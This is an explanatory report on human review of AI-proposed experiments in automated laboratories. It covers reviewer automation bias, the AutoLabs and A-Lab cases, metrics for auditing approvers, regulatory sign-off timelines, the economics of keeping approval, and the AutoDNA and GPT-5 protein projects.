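|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians dropped a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the model in only 17 of the 736 decisions, about 2%. But this could have happened in only 48 decisions, so physicians gave way in 35% of those. A laboratory that divides reviewer errors by all decisions will therefore underestimate how often its reviewers fail when the model is wrong.

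The effect of the sources is less certain because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously. Showing convincing and unconvincing sources at random would have tested the effect better.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range of earlier medical studies. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

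Rosbach and colleagues also describe a measure of how far advice moves a numerical judgement:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a chemist expects a yield of 40%, sees that the model predicts 60% and changes her estimate to 50%, she has given the model's prediction a weight of 0.5. That may be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. It becomes a problem if she gives wrong predictions as much weight as right ones.

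Two other experiments suggest why reviewers let errors through. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Reviewers could likewise reject fewer flawed proposals if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a long form.

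*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. A scientist whose own furnace time is at stake has more reason to check. But the physicians and pathologists in the 2026 studies were also working in their own fields, so expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. No patient depended on their answers, however, and they might have been more careful in a clinic.

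Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. In a laboratory, the reviewer could look at the settings and earlier results, record a provisional decision and only then read the model's reasons. This protection is incomplete, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first. But it leaves a record of each time a reviewer changed a rejection to an approval after reading the model's reasons, and a second scientist could check those cases.

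### What AutoLabs and its expert missed

AutoLabs, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), uses language-model agents to translate a scientist's goals into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and stirs samples. Its safeguards include automatic self-checks and human review before execution. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that this translation could previously take weeks. If AutoLabs saves most of that time, even a careful two-hour review would be short by comparison.

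In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments for which they had written the correct procedures. They ran each version ten times and compared two kinds of self-check. In guided checks, the model works through a list of common errors, such as using the wrong set of vials. In unguided checks, it rereads the whole procedure and can revise it up to five times.

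Guided checks were better at correcting the steps, including missing or misordered ones, while unguided checks were better at correcting the amounts of chemicals. Unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others. Some mistakes remained. Versions that used a reasoning model throughout often split the addition of water into several needless steps, even though both their instructions and the self-checks prohibited this.

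The team then brought in three data scientists and software engineers, who answered the system's questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their procedures were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced alone. A systems engineer who knew the robot well corrected mistakes, which improved most of the procedures. For example, the engineer noticed that one calculation left out density and that a solid should have been added first.

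The same engineer overlooked missing stirring commands in the third experiment, and caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates in the fourth. In the fifth, the engineer missed a stirring rate of zero and an unnecessary delay. Panapitiya and colleagues explain that such details are easy to miss when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. The version under review probably included guided self-checks, because that design had done best in the automated tests. If it did, those checks also failed to catch the errors.

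The test involved only one expert, so it can't show how often reviewers in general would miss these things. It also provides little evidence about the finished experiments, because the robot fully carried out only two of the five, according to R&D World. Still, a laboratory could easily program a rule that every heated plate needs a cap and a stirring rate. The reviewer could then spend her time judging whether the chemistry makes sense.

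### Why earlier approval would not have settled the A-Lab dispute

Some errors appear only after the experiment has run. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders and measure how the products scatter X-rays. Software analyzes the diffraction pattern to check whether the target compound has formed and, if not, adjusts the recipe. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

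In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds they counted as full successes, and many of these had more than one problem.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
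| The structure used for the fit differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns whether two metals in a crystal occupy separate, regular positions (an ordered form) or mix at random over the same positions (a disordered form). The A-Lab's targets were ordered, but chemists often already knew a disordered version. The ordered form of one target, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21.1°. The measured pattern had no such peak, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made a long-known mixed oxide. For a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the two forms should give almost identical patterns, so X-ray diffraction alone couldn't show which one had formed.

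A scientist approving these experiments beforehand would have seen a formula, a list of powders and a heating programme, all of which might have been reasonable. The data with the missing peak didn't exist yet. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days. Approving each one would have added about 357 decisions without testing the conclusions. A chemist checking the verdict on each target would have had 58 decisions to make, and the furnaces could have kept running. The check should come soon after the measurement, because the software won't normally try another recipe if it has wrongly recorded a success.

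An earlier review could have helped with the choice of targets, though it would not have corrected the poor fits. The A-Lab treated a compound as new if it appeared in a database of predicted materials but not in a database of known crystal structures. Leeman and colleagues object that the second database lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones. A chemist reading the target list might have recognised five lead–antimony oxides whose disordered forms were in the literature by the 1980s. She could then have removed them or asked for proof that they were ordered.

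In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) drop the claim that the compounds were all new to science, and say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform. They defend most of the identifications, which Leeman and colleagues had disputed. After analysing the patterns again by hand, they upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the table.) Reviewers checked the new analysis after publication.

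The problem also occurs outside the A-Lab. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that a tantalum–chromium oxide proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen was also a known disordered compound. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who was not involved in the critique, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person should analyse such data until AI systems can handle this kind of disorder.

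### Five signs to track

A laboratory can monitor its approval step with a few figures, most of which are available from the approval log. No single figure is enough to show whether the review is more than a formality.

| Sign | What might cause concern | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Almost everything passes | The proposals are good |
| Time per decision | The reviewer takes seconds | The proposal repeats one she has already studied |
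| Reasons for rejection | They are vague, or always the same | One fault keeps recurring |
| Agreement between two reviewers | It is close to chance | The proposals are hard to tell apart |
| Detection of planted flaws | Many get through | The planted flaws are trivial |

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same rate. If 950 of 1,000 proposals are sound and 50 contain a serious mistake, a careful reviewer who passes 98% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones approves 941 in total, including 10 flawed ones. A careless reviewer who approves 940 at random lets through about 47 flawed ones.

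Time per decision should run from when the reviewer opens a proposal to when she decides, because the time since it arrived mostly measures how long it waited in the queue. Nobody can read a two-page procedure in four seconds, so very short times are good evidence that she didn't read it. Long times are only weak evidence that she did, since she may have been doing something else. Comparing quiet and busy days also helps. If she takes five minutes per proposal on a quiet day and 40 seconds on a busy one, the laboratory is probably sending her too many.

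A reviewer's reasons for rejecting experiments show whether she adds knowledge, as in the catalyst example, or only repeats the model's low predictions. Sorting the reasons by subject can also reveal a blind spot. A reviewer who has made 60 objections about chemicals and none about stirring or caps may be missing the same details that the AutoLabs expert missed. But the stirring and caps may also have been right every time, and the log doesn't show which explanation is correct.

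To measure agreement, a second scientist reviews a random sample without seeing the first one's decisions. The raw agreement rate is misleading when most proposals are approved. Two people who each approve 94% of proposals at random will agree 89% of the time. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, the chance-corrected measure used for the Novartis chemists, is only about 0.1. A high kappa shows that the reviewers apply similar standards, but those standards may be wrong. Both reviewers may also have been persuaded by the same explanation from the model, so the second should work without seeing the model's reasons.

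Planting flawed proposals is the most direct test of whether a reviewer notices mistakes. Software developers already use a similar test. *LabCompiler* (2026), for instance, tests a program that corrects laboratory protocols on both controlled and naturally occurring errors. A laboratory could take real proposals and add faults from its own history, such as a missing cap, a wrong unit or a solvent heated above its boiling point. The control software must refuse to run these proposals even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that some proposals are planted, but not which ones.

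If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted flaws, her detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 61% to 92%. At four planted flaws a week, planting 30 takes almost eight weeks. The result covers only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and reviewers may look harder because they know about the test. It also doesn't show whether they reject sound experiments. Finding that out requires running some of the rejected proposals, as described earlier.

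The same test can show how easily the model's explanations sway a reviewer. The laboratory would attach a convincing explanation to a randomly chosen half of the planted flaws and none to the rest. About 15 flaws of each kind would usually be enough to detect a gap between the two halves as large as the one among the physicians (92% versus 35%).

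## Planning around legally required sign-offs

A laboratory can redesign or drop the approval steps described so far, but not the institutional sign-offs that law, a regulator or a funder requires before certain experiments may start. Whether an experiment needs a sign-off depends on what it involves, so a test on mice needs the same permission whether a professor or a language model proposed it. Most work on dyes, catalysts and computer chips needs no sign-off, although ordinary safety rules apply. A drug programme often needs its first sign-off when a compound moves from cell cultures to animals.

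### Who approves what

The people who give these approvals normally review a protocol, the written plan that the research must follow. Once they approve it, the laboratory can carry out every experiment it covers. An amendment is a change to the approved protocol.

| Experiment | Who decides | What they approve | How long it lasts | Changes that need approval first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research with people | An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK | The protocol, consent forms and recruitment material | US: riskier studies need a new review at least once a year. UK: normally until the study ends | US: almost any change, unless it removes an immediate hazard. UK: substantial changes |
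| Animals, US | The institution's animal care and use committee | An animal-use protocol | Up to three years | Species, number of animals, procedures, pain relief |
| Animals, UK | The Home Office | A project licence | Up to five years | Anything outside the licensed programme of work |
| Genetic and pathogen work, US | The institution's biosafety committee and, for some work, a federal agency | A description of the organisms, genes and containment | The institution decides, often three years | New organisms, riskier genes, weaker containment |
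| First trial of a drug | The national regulator and an ethics board | The protocol, with data on the drug and how the company makes it | Usually the length of the trial | Dose, new treatment groups, stopping rules |

UK animal research requires a licence for the project, one for each person who carries out procedures, and one for the building. According to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*, inspectors weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit before they recommend a project. In the US, National Institutes of Health guidelines allow some low-risk genetic work to start as soon as the scientist notifies the biosafety committee, without waiting for its approval.

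One experiment can need several sign-offs. Testing a gene therapy in mice, for example, requires both animal and biosafety approval. If the laboratory applies for both at once, only the slower review delays the work.

### How long reviews take, and who uses the time

The best national figures come from the UK, where the Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees research ethics. Ethics committees gave a final opinion on 3,990 studies in 2025. The median review took 29 days for commercial studies and 28 for others, according to HRA's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). A lighter procedure for studies that raise few ethical issues took a median of 20 days across 846 studies, according to HRA's *Proportionate Review*. Drug trials also need approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which took a median of 29 days on initial trial applications in September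 2026, against a target of 30, according to its performance data (2026).

Review times vary more elsewhere. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports a median of 35 days at 45 centres in lower- and middle-income countries, with the middle half between 17 and 66 days. More than half of the committees met only every one to two months. An application that just misses a meeting waits for the next one, just as a cell culture that finishes an hour after a scientist's daily review waits until the next day.

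These totals don't show how long each party held the application. *The NJ Alliance for Clinical and Translational Science (NJ ACTS) experience* (Thaman, Tafuto and colleagues, 2022) divides the time at Rutgers University in the US between the applicants, the reviewers and the board's office staff. The next table compares its figures with those from two other places.

| Where and when | Ethics board's time | Applicants' time |
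|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, 2019 | 22.1 days on average (office staff 20.1, reviewers 2.0) | 9.0 days on average to respond |
| Rutgers, COVID-19 studies, 2020 | 5.8 days on average (office staff 4.5, reviewers 1.3) | 3.8 days on average to respond |
| Kenyan research programme, COVID-19 studies, 2020–21 | Median of 19 days to first feedback | Median of 24 days to respond |
| One study at 14 ethics boards, published 2013 | 14 days on average | 45 days on average before applying |

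The Kenyan figures come from *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees*, and the figures in the last row come from *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013).

At Rutgers in 2019, the process took about 31 days and reviewers had the application for two of them, so faster reviewers would have saved very little time. An applicant who replied in three days instead of nine would have shortened the process by a fifth. In the study at 14 sites, local investigators took three times as long to apply as the boards took to decide. Patel and colleagues think unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules may explain this.

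Approval also takes up only part of the time needed to start a trial. HRA's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026) gives an average of 41 days for the combined ethics and regulatory review. Clinical Trials Arena (2026) reports a median of 122 days from application to first participant for applications between April and September 2025. Subtracting an average from a median gives only a rough estimate, but well over half of the time seems to have gone on other steps, such as preparing hospitals and finding participants.

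A laboratory with an animal or biosafety protocol will find fewer published figures on approval times, but it can ask its own committee for the dates of the last 20 applications, with the applicants' time counted separately. The slowest few are as useful as the median because they show how late the work might start.

### Legal deadlines and recent changes

New UK rules for drug trials took effect on 28 April 2026. HRA's *The approvals process for applications* sets out the time limits in calendar days. The authorities have 7 days to check that an application is complete and 30 days for the initial review. If they ask for more information, the company or university running the trial (the sponsor) has up to 60 days to reply, and the authorities then have 10 days to decide. The process can therefore take 107 days, of which the sponsor controls 60. If the authorities need outside expert advice,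 they can extend the initial review from 30 days to 120.

| Place | Time allowed for a decision on a new drug trial |
|---|---|
| UK | 30 days after the completeness check, plus 10 after any reply from the sponsor |
| European Union, now | Up to 106 days for a trial in several countries |
| European Union, proposed | Up to 75 days, or 47 if the authorities need no more information |
| US | 30 days, after which the trial may start unless the regulator has put it on hold |
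| China | 60 working days, or 30 for certain innovative drugs |

The US time covers only review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial also needs an ethics board's approval. China's 30-day route began in September 2025.

The European figures come from Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025). The shorter limits are part of the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), which was still a proposal in May 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026). Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the earliest likely date for final adoption. Anyone applying now should therefore plan on 106 days. Despite its name, the act would change the rules for all medicines, including those made by ordinary chemistry.

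The UK also changed how it handles amendments, which it now calls modifications. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* sorts them by their effect. A minor modification needs no approval under the trial regulations, and the sponsor only has to keep a record of it. A substantial modification, such as changing the dose, adding a treatment group or changing the rules for stopping the trial, needs approval first. Approval normally takes up to 35 days after the completeness check. The sponsor can make a substantial modification before approval only if participants need urgent protection.

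Some low-risk substantial changes now qualify for a faster path called Route B, in which the MHRA approves them automatically within 14 days. For example, a change qualifies if the EU or US authorities have already accepted it on the same documents and the trial is not the drug's first in humans. But if the ethics committee also has to review the change, the decision can still take 35 days. Every change in an application must qualify for Route B, so adding one new dose to a list of low-risk changes puts the whole list on the slower path.

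Pathogen research has become harder to plan in the US. A May 2025 executive order told federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit, until a new policy was in place. A biosafety committee can't lift such a suspension, so a laboratory has to check its funder's current policy as well.

### Spreading one review over many experiments

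A single 60-day review that covers 1,000 experiments adds less total delay than requiring the four-hour approval from earlier examples before each one. The review averages about 1.4 hours per experiment, while the four-hour waits would add up to 167 days.

The advantage shrinks each time the protocol needs an amendment. If the first review takes $R$ days, each of $m$ amendments takes $A$ days and the protocol covers $N$ experiments, the average delay per experiment is

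$$w = \frac{R + mA}{N}.$$

The table applies the formula to 1,000 experiments, assuming that the laboratory stops during every review.

| Arrangement (illustration) | Total review time | Delay per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One 60-day review | 60 days | 1.4 hours |
| The same, plus a 35-day amendment after every 250 experiments | 165 days | 4.0 hours |
| The same, plus a 35-day amendment after every 50 experiments | 725 days | 17.4 hours |
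| The same, but each amendment takes 60 days | 1,200 days | 28.8 hours |

Suppose the laboratory runs 20 experiments a day. If it needs only one review, it finishes 110 days after applying. If it also needs a 35-day amendment after every 50 experiments, it stops to wait after every two and a half days of work and takes more than two years to finish. A second robot would then save less than a month, because the equipment is idle most of that time.

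The average doesn't show that all 60 days of review come before the first result. If the idea fails after 100 experiments, the review has added 14.4 hours per experiment. Once the protocol has approval, though, the model can use each new result immediately, whereas daily approval repeatedly interrupts the search.

An earlier review can also speed up approval at later sites. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a US trial of a medical device for children in which several hospitals agreed to rely on one ethics board. Approval took 11 months at the first hospital and averaged one month at the others.

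### Applying for a range

A scientist who plans to let a model choose experiments should apply for approval of a range of settings, because a list of exact settings would need amending as soon as the model learned something. In an invented example, an application to study drug-carrying nanoparticles in mice might cover particles of 50 to 150 nanometres, four coatings, doses up to 5 mg per kg and no more than 200 animals. It would also state what the scientists will measure, how they will choose the next dose and when they must stop. The committee would want evidence that the highest dose is justified.

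The range needs firm limits. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* reports that the MHRA had objected to applications for first trials in people because they gave no maximum dose or maximum number of dose groups, or had unclear stopping rules. But the regulator doesn't insist on one question per trial. At *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting* in 2019, an MHRA assessor acknowledged that the agency might once have seemed overly cautious about unusual designs and said it had come to see the benefits of flexibility.

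The application should also describe the model's role. If the protocol names one version of the software, installing an update may require an amendment. If the protocol instead describes the selection rule and its limits, the team can probably retrain the model on new results without an amendment, but they should settle this with the committee before the campaign starts.

Applying early lets the review overlap with work that needs no sign-off. In the mouse study, the team could use the time to make particles, check that they stay stable and test them in established cell lines. If the team spends 45 days of a 60-day review on work the project needed anyway, the delay is only 15 days, or about 22 minutes per experiment over 1,000 experiments. The model can also use the cell results to rank the candidates, so the first mice aren't used to test particles that fall apart in blood.

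Applying too early can waste time, because early results may show that the scientists asked for the wrong range. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments* summarises two studies of commercial trials by Getz and colleagues, who found that 57% and 58.8% of trials had at least one amendment. They judged that between a third and 45% of amendments were avoidable. A few weeks of pilot work before applying may therefore save more time than it takes, especially if it shows where the best results are likely to lie.

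The sponsor should also have someone ready to answer the regulator's questions. MHRA's *Common issues identified during clinical trial applications* says that more than half of applications need additional information, and that following the available guidance would prevent many of the requests. If the only person who understands the model is away when the questions arrive, the sponsor may use most of its 60 days to reply.

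A project plan should use the legal time limit for review, or the slowest recent cases, as well as the average review time. Reviews can slow down when staff leave. *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* describes a survey of UK units that run early trials, taken after many experienced MHRA staff had left. First responses used to come within 15 days, but two-thirds of the units said that half of their 2022 applications had waited 30 days. Approval for a UK drug trial also lapses if nobody has joined within two years and the sponsor has no extension, according to HRA's *Transforming the UK's clinical trial landscape*.

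### When the model proposes something outside the protocol

The software should treat the approved range as a hard limit, including any caps on frequency and totals. If the licence allows 5 mg per kg once a week in up to 200 mice, the software must not propose giving that dose every day or using more than 200 mice. The laboratory cannot change these limits itself, as it can the voluntary limits on a campaign.

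Suppose the results keep improving as the dose rises, and the model calculates that 8 mg per kg would be best. The software rejects the proposal, records it and moves on to the best candidate within the permitted range. Nobody in the laboratory can authorise the higher dose, including the scientist who holds the licence. She can drop the idea, explore it in cell cultures, or apply for an amendment. If the change would turn the project into a different study, she needs to submit a new application instead.

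If the campaign has 40 days of approved experiments left and an amendment takes 35, she can apply now without losing time. If only ten days are left, the equipment will be idle for 25. When the model keeps proposing doses near the upper limit, that is an early sign that she may need an amendment, so the software could alert her when, say, three of the last ten proposals fell outside the range.

She may also want to combine several changes in one application, as long as none of them slows down the rest. In the EU, a sponsor can currently have only one substantial modification under review in each country, so a trivial change can hold up an important one. TransPerfect's *Potential Impact of the EU Biotech Act Proposal on Clinical Trial Activities*, from a company that sells services to sponsors, says the proposed act would allow several at once if they don't depend on each other. The act would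 also cut the time limit for reviewing each one from 95 days to 47, or 33 if the authorities have no questions.

If an unapproved experiment has already run, the team must normally stop that work and report it. Restarting can take time. The MHRA, for example, requires approval to restart a drug trial after a temporary halt, even if the protocol hasn't changed.

### Delay and harm

Critics argue that these reviews can kill people by delaying treatment. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, claims that delays from ethics boards cause more deaths than the boards prevent, and wants terminally ill patients to have more say over the risks they take. He cites a study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days, and a stroke trial in which the median time from the first application to a site's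 opening was 784 days.

Both figures show that trials start slowly, but neither measures the review alone. The 216 days include the time before the researchers applied, and the 784 days include everything else a hospital had to do before it could open the trial. Pearce's better evidence is the Real-Time IRB project, which cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, so at least some of the original wait was unnecessary.

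Pearce was replying to Min-Fu Tsan and Robert Steel. Tsan had objected that Pearce offered no data on delays, and that a US rule requiring a single board for federally funded studies at several sites had solved the problem of repeated reviews. Pearce answered that the rule doesn't cover most industry trials, and that later studies found it had often moved the work elsewhere or added to it. Steel shared some of Pearce's frustration but argued that some protection of patients from their own choices is beneficial, and that easier access to experimental drugs could delay reliable data for everyone else.

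It is much harder to show that review delays cause deaths than to show that reviews cause delay. Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market, so starting their trials sooner would not have saved the patients who were waiting. The estimate would also have to account for the people the reviews protected. That number is hard to measure because nobody may run a rejected trial to see who gets hurt, whereas a laboratory can run a sample of the experiments its reviewer rejected.

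The case for review rests mainly on history and on what reviewers find. From 1932 to 1972, US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated in order to study the disease. Congress passed the law behind today's ethics boards in 1974, after the study had become public. The dose limits and stopping rules that the MHRA found missing determine how many volunteers receive a harmful dose before someone stops the trial. The MHRA eventually approves up to 95% of applications, so its reviewers mostly change trials and seldom prevent them. The approval rate doesn't show how many trials became safer through those changes.

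Approval doesn't guarantee safety. In London in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving the experimental antibody TGN1412 in quick succession, in a trial that had passed its reviews. European guidance now advises giving a new drug to one volunteer first and waiting before dosing others. In animal research, Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, counted more than 22,000 animals in breaches reported in 2024 (*Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches*). Licences did not prevent those breaches, but without them inspectors would have had no agreed limits to enforce.

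### Tests of faster review

Regulators have tried faster review, but mostly without measuring its effect on safety. The MHRA piloted one such process, Route B, from October 2025 to March 2026. Its *Route B substantial modifications pilot* (2026) reports that 26 applications took an average of 7 days to process, compared with a normal limit of 35. All the changes were low-risk, and the results include no comparison group or safety outcomes. Even if none of the 26 led to a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as 11%.

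A larger study covered more than 4,600 trial applications and amendments in the first year after August 2023, when the MHRA began matching the depth of review to the risk. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA*, 99% of initial applications met the 30-day limit. The agency attributes its shorter approval times partly to AI tools that help assessors, for example by finding common issues in past applications. Several things changed at once, so the figures don't show how much the tools contributed.

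During the pandemic, Rutgers cut the average approval time for COVID-19 studies to less than ten days. The average for other studies also fell, from about 31 days to 27, even though the number of new applications almost doubled. Office staff accounted for most of the time saved. Reviewers took four days over the other studies instead of two, which suggests that the urgent work displaced some of their other reviewing. Thaman and colleagues measured speed, enrolment and funding, so their study doesn't show whether the faster boards missed anything.

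More tests of faster review are under way. The EU's FAST-EU pilot began in January 2026, and the MHRA's *14-day assessment stepwise implementation programme for Phase 1 clinical trials* aims to complete the first assessment of qualifying early trials in two weeks by the end of 2026. To find out whether speed affects safety, a regulator could randomly assign low-risk applications to fast or standard review and compare the problems that followed. Detecting a rise in the problem rate from 5% to 10% would take about 870 applications. The MHRA receives 950 to 1,000 applications a year and expects about one in five trials to qualify for its new fast-track notification route, so a test limited to those trials would last between four and five years.

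## Deciding whether to keep approval under economic pressure

The law requires some sign-offs, but a laboratory's owner can drop the others at any time, and idle equipment is an obvious reason to do so. The cost of idle equipment appears in the accounts every month, but the savings from accidents that reviewers prevented do not. An owner who wants to compare the two fairly has to estimate both.

### The price of an idle hour

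Suppose a laboratory buys $20 million of equipment and writes it off over five years, or 43,800 hours. Each hour then costs about $457. If the equipment stands idle for four hours while an experiment waits for approval, the wait costs about $1,830. A review with a 1% chance of preventing a loss therefore pays for itself only if that loss exceeds about $183,000.

The reviewer's time adds to the cost. In general, review pays when

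$$qL > hD + rt,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the review prevents a loss, $L$ is the size of the loss, $h$ is the hourly cost of the equipment and $D$ is the number of hours it stands idle because of the approval. The reviewer costs $r$ an hour and spends $t$ hours. Half an hour at $120 an hour adds $60, which raises the break-even loss only slightly, to about $189,000.

The chance $q$ is smaller than the share of dangerous proposals. If 2% of proposals would cause the loss and the reviewer catches half of them, $q$ is 1%. If the control software would have blocked half of the proposals the reviewer catches, $q$ drops to 0.5% and the break-even loss doubles to about $377,000.

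The $457 is an accounting average, and the actual cost of an idle hour may be lower or higher. The owner has already paid for the equipment, so an idle hour loses money only if the laboratory had something useful to run. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* claims that many automated systems sit underused because they suit only one or two workflows, though Ginkgo has an interest in saying this because it sells more flexible automation. If a system is underused, a four-hour wait may cost nothing. But a laboratory with paying customers waiting loses the income from work it can't fit in, which could be far more than $457 an hour.

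### How overlap, cheap samples and hazards change the answer

The next table applies the formula to several invented cases. The reviewer takes half an hour in each.

| What review might prevent | Equipment idle | Cost of review | Loss | Chance of prevention at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to an instrument | 4 hours | $1,890 | $100,000 | 1.9% |
| The same damage, with approval during the previous run | None | $60 | $100,000 | 0.06% |
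| A spoiled cheap sample | 4 hours | $1,890 | $500 | Review can't pay |
| A spoiled cheap sample, with approval during the previous run | None | $60 | $500 | 12% |
| Loss of a sample that took a year to make | 4 hours | $1,890 | $200,000 | 0.9% |
| A fire | 4 hours | $1,890 | $5 million | 0.04% |

Letting the scientist approve the next experiment while the equipment is busy makes the largest difference. It cuts the cost of review to about a thirtieth, although the model then has to propose that experiment without the latest result. A review that stops the equipment for four hours would lose money on a $500 sample even if it were certain to save the sample.

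In the case of the fire, review pays for itself if it prevents one fire in about every 2,650 experiments. No laboratory can check a figure like that against its own records, because even a thousand runs without a fire are compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, eight times the break-even rate. The owner has to judge the hazard from the materials, temperatures and pressures involved.

### What AutoDNA did without people

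Some developers now claim to run experiments with almost no human involvement. But the review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* still calls lights-out biofoundries a "long-term vision". These are automated laboratories for engineering biology that run for long periods with nobody present and no human sign-off on individual experiments.

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, comes closer than most. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026, according to 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026). A user types a request, and a group of language-model agents searches the literature, chooses reagents, writes the control code, runs more than 20 kinds of equipment and adjusts the procedure to the results. In its largest test, AutoDNA used 11,382 equipment operations to convert a short text into DNA, store it and read it back without error. A news report, Freedom Bunker's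 *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), adds that the system matched the yields of expert-optimised DNA synthesis, ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster and identified a cancer mutation.

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint, describes the work in more detail, with somewhat different figures. It reports that the storage test took 162.9 hours, during which people only refilled reagents. In another test, the agents raised the average yield of each synthesis step from 93% to 98% by changing a washing buffer, adding a surfactant and increasing several concentrations. When they then shortened the reaction time, the yield fell, and they stopped.

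Wu and colleagues' speed figures compare AutoDNA's scheduling with running the same work one job after another, so they don't measure the effect of removing approval. Three requests from different users took 304 minutes instead of 473 because the software moved one job from a busy heater to a free instrument that could also do it. A laboratory could schedule its equipment this way and still have a person approve each request. Waiting four hours for approval before the storage test would have lengthened it by 2.5%.

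People also made choices that readers may overlook when a system is called "autonomous". In a test for genetic sequences, the user named the method, asked for a reading every five minutes and set the threshold for a positive result. In the synthesis test, the user told the system to put yield before speed. Such a request works much like a campaign approval, but without a budget or stopping conditions. People restock and maintain the equipment too, and 中村 points out that the work covers particular experiments on equipment that people had prepared.

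The preprint describes checks on reagent stocks, code and instrument availability, but none on whether a requested DNA sequence could be dangerous. This hardly mattered in the storage test, where the strands were only eight letters long. But Wu and colleagues want to serve non-specialists, and a laboratory that offered them longer DNA would need a person or reliable software to screen the requests.

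### What people did in the GPT-5 protein work

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a software-controlled robotic laboratory in Boston. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. In each of six rounds, the language model GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions and robots ran them. The model received the results before designing the next round.

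Smith, Wong and colleagues report running more than 580 plates and 36,000 reaction mixtures in six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 of ingredients per gram, 40% less than the published benchmark of $698. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set that benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The preprint had not been peer reviewed.

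R&D World notes that $422 is not the full cost of manufacturing.

| Task | What the software or robots did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | GPT-5 chose the mixtures | Set the goal, the plate layout, and the permitted reagents and volumes |
| Checking | A validation program rejected designs the robots couldn't run | Wrote its rules, and a scoring guide for the last round |
| Supplying | GPT-5 suggested and ranked new reagents | Bought, prepared and loaded them |
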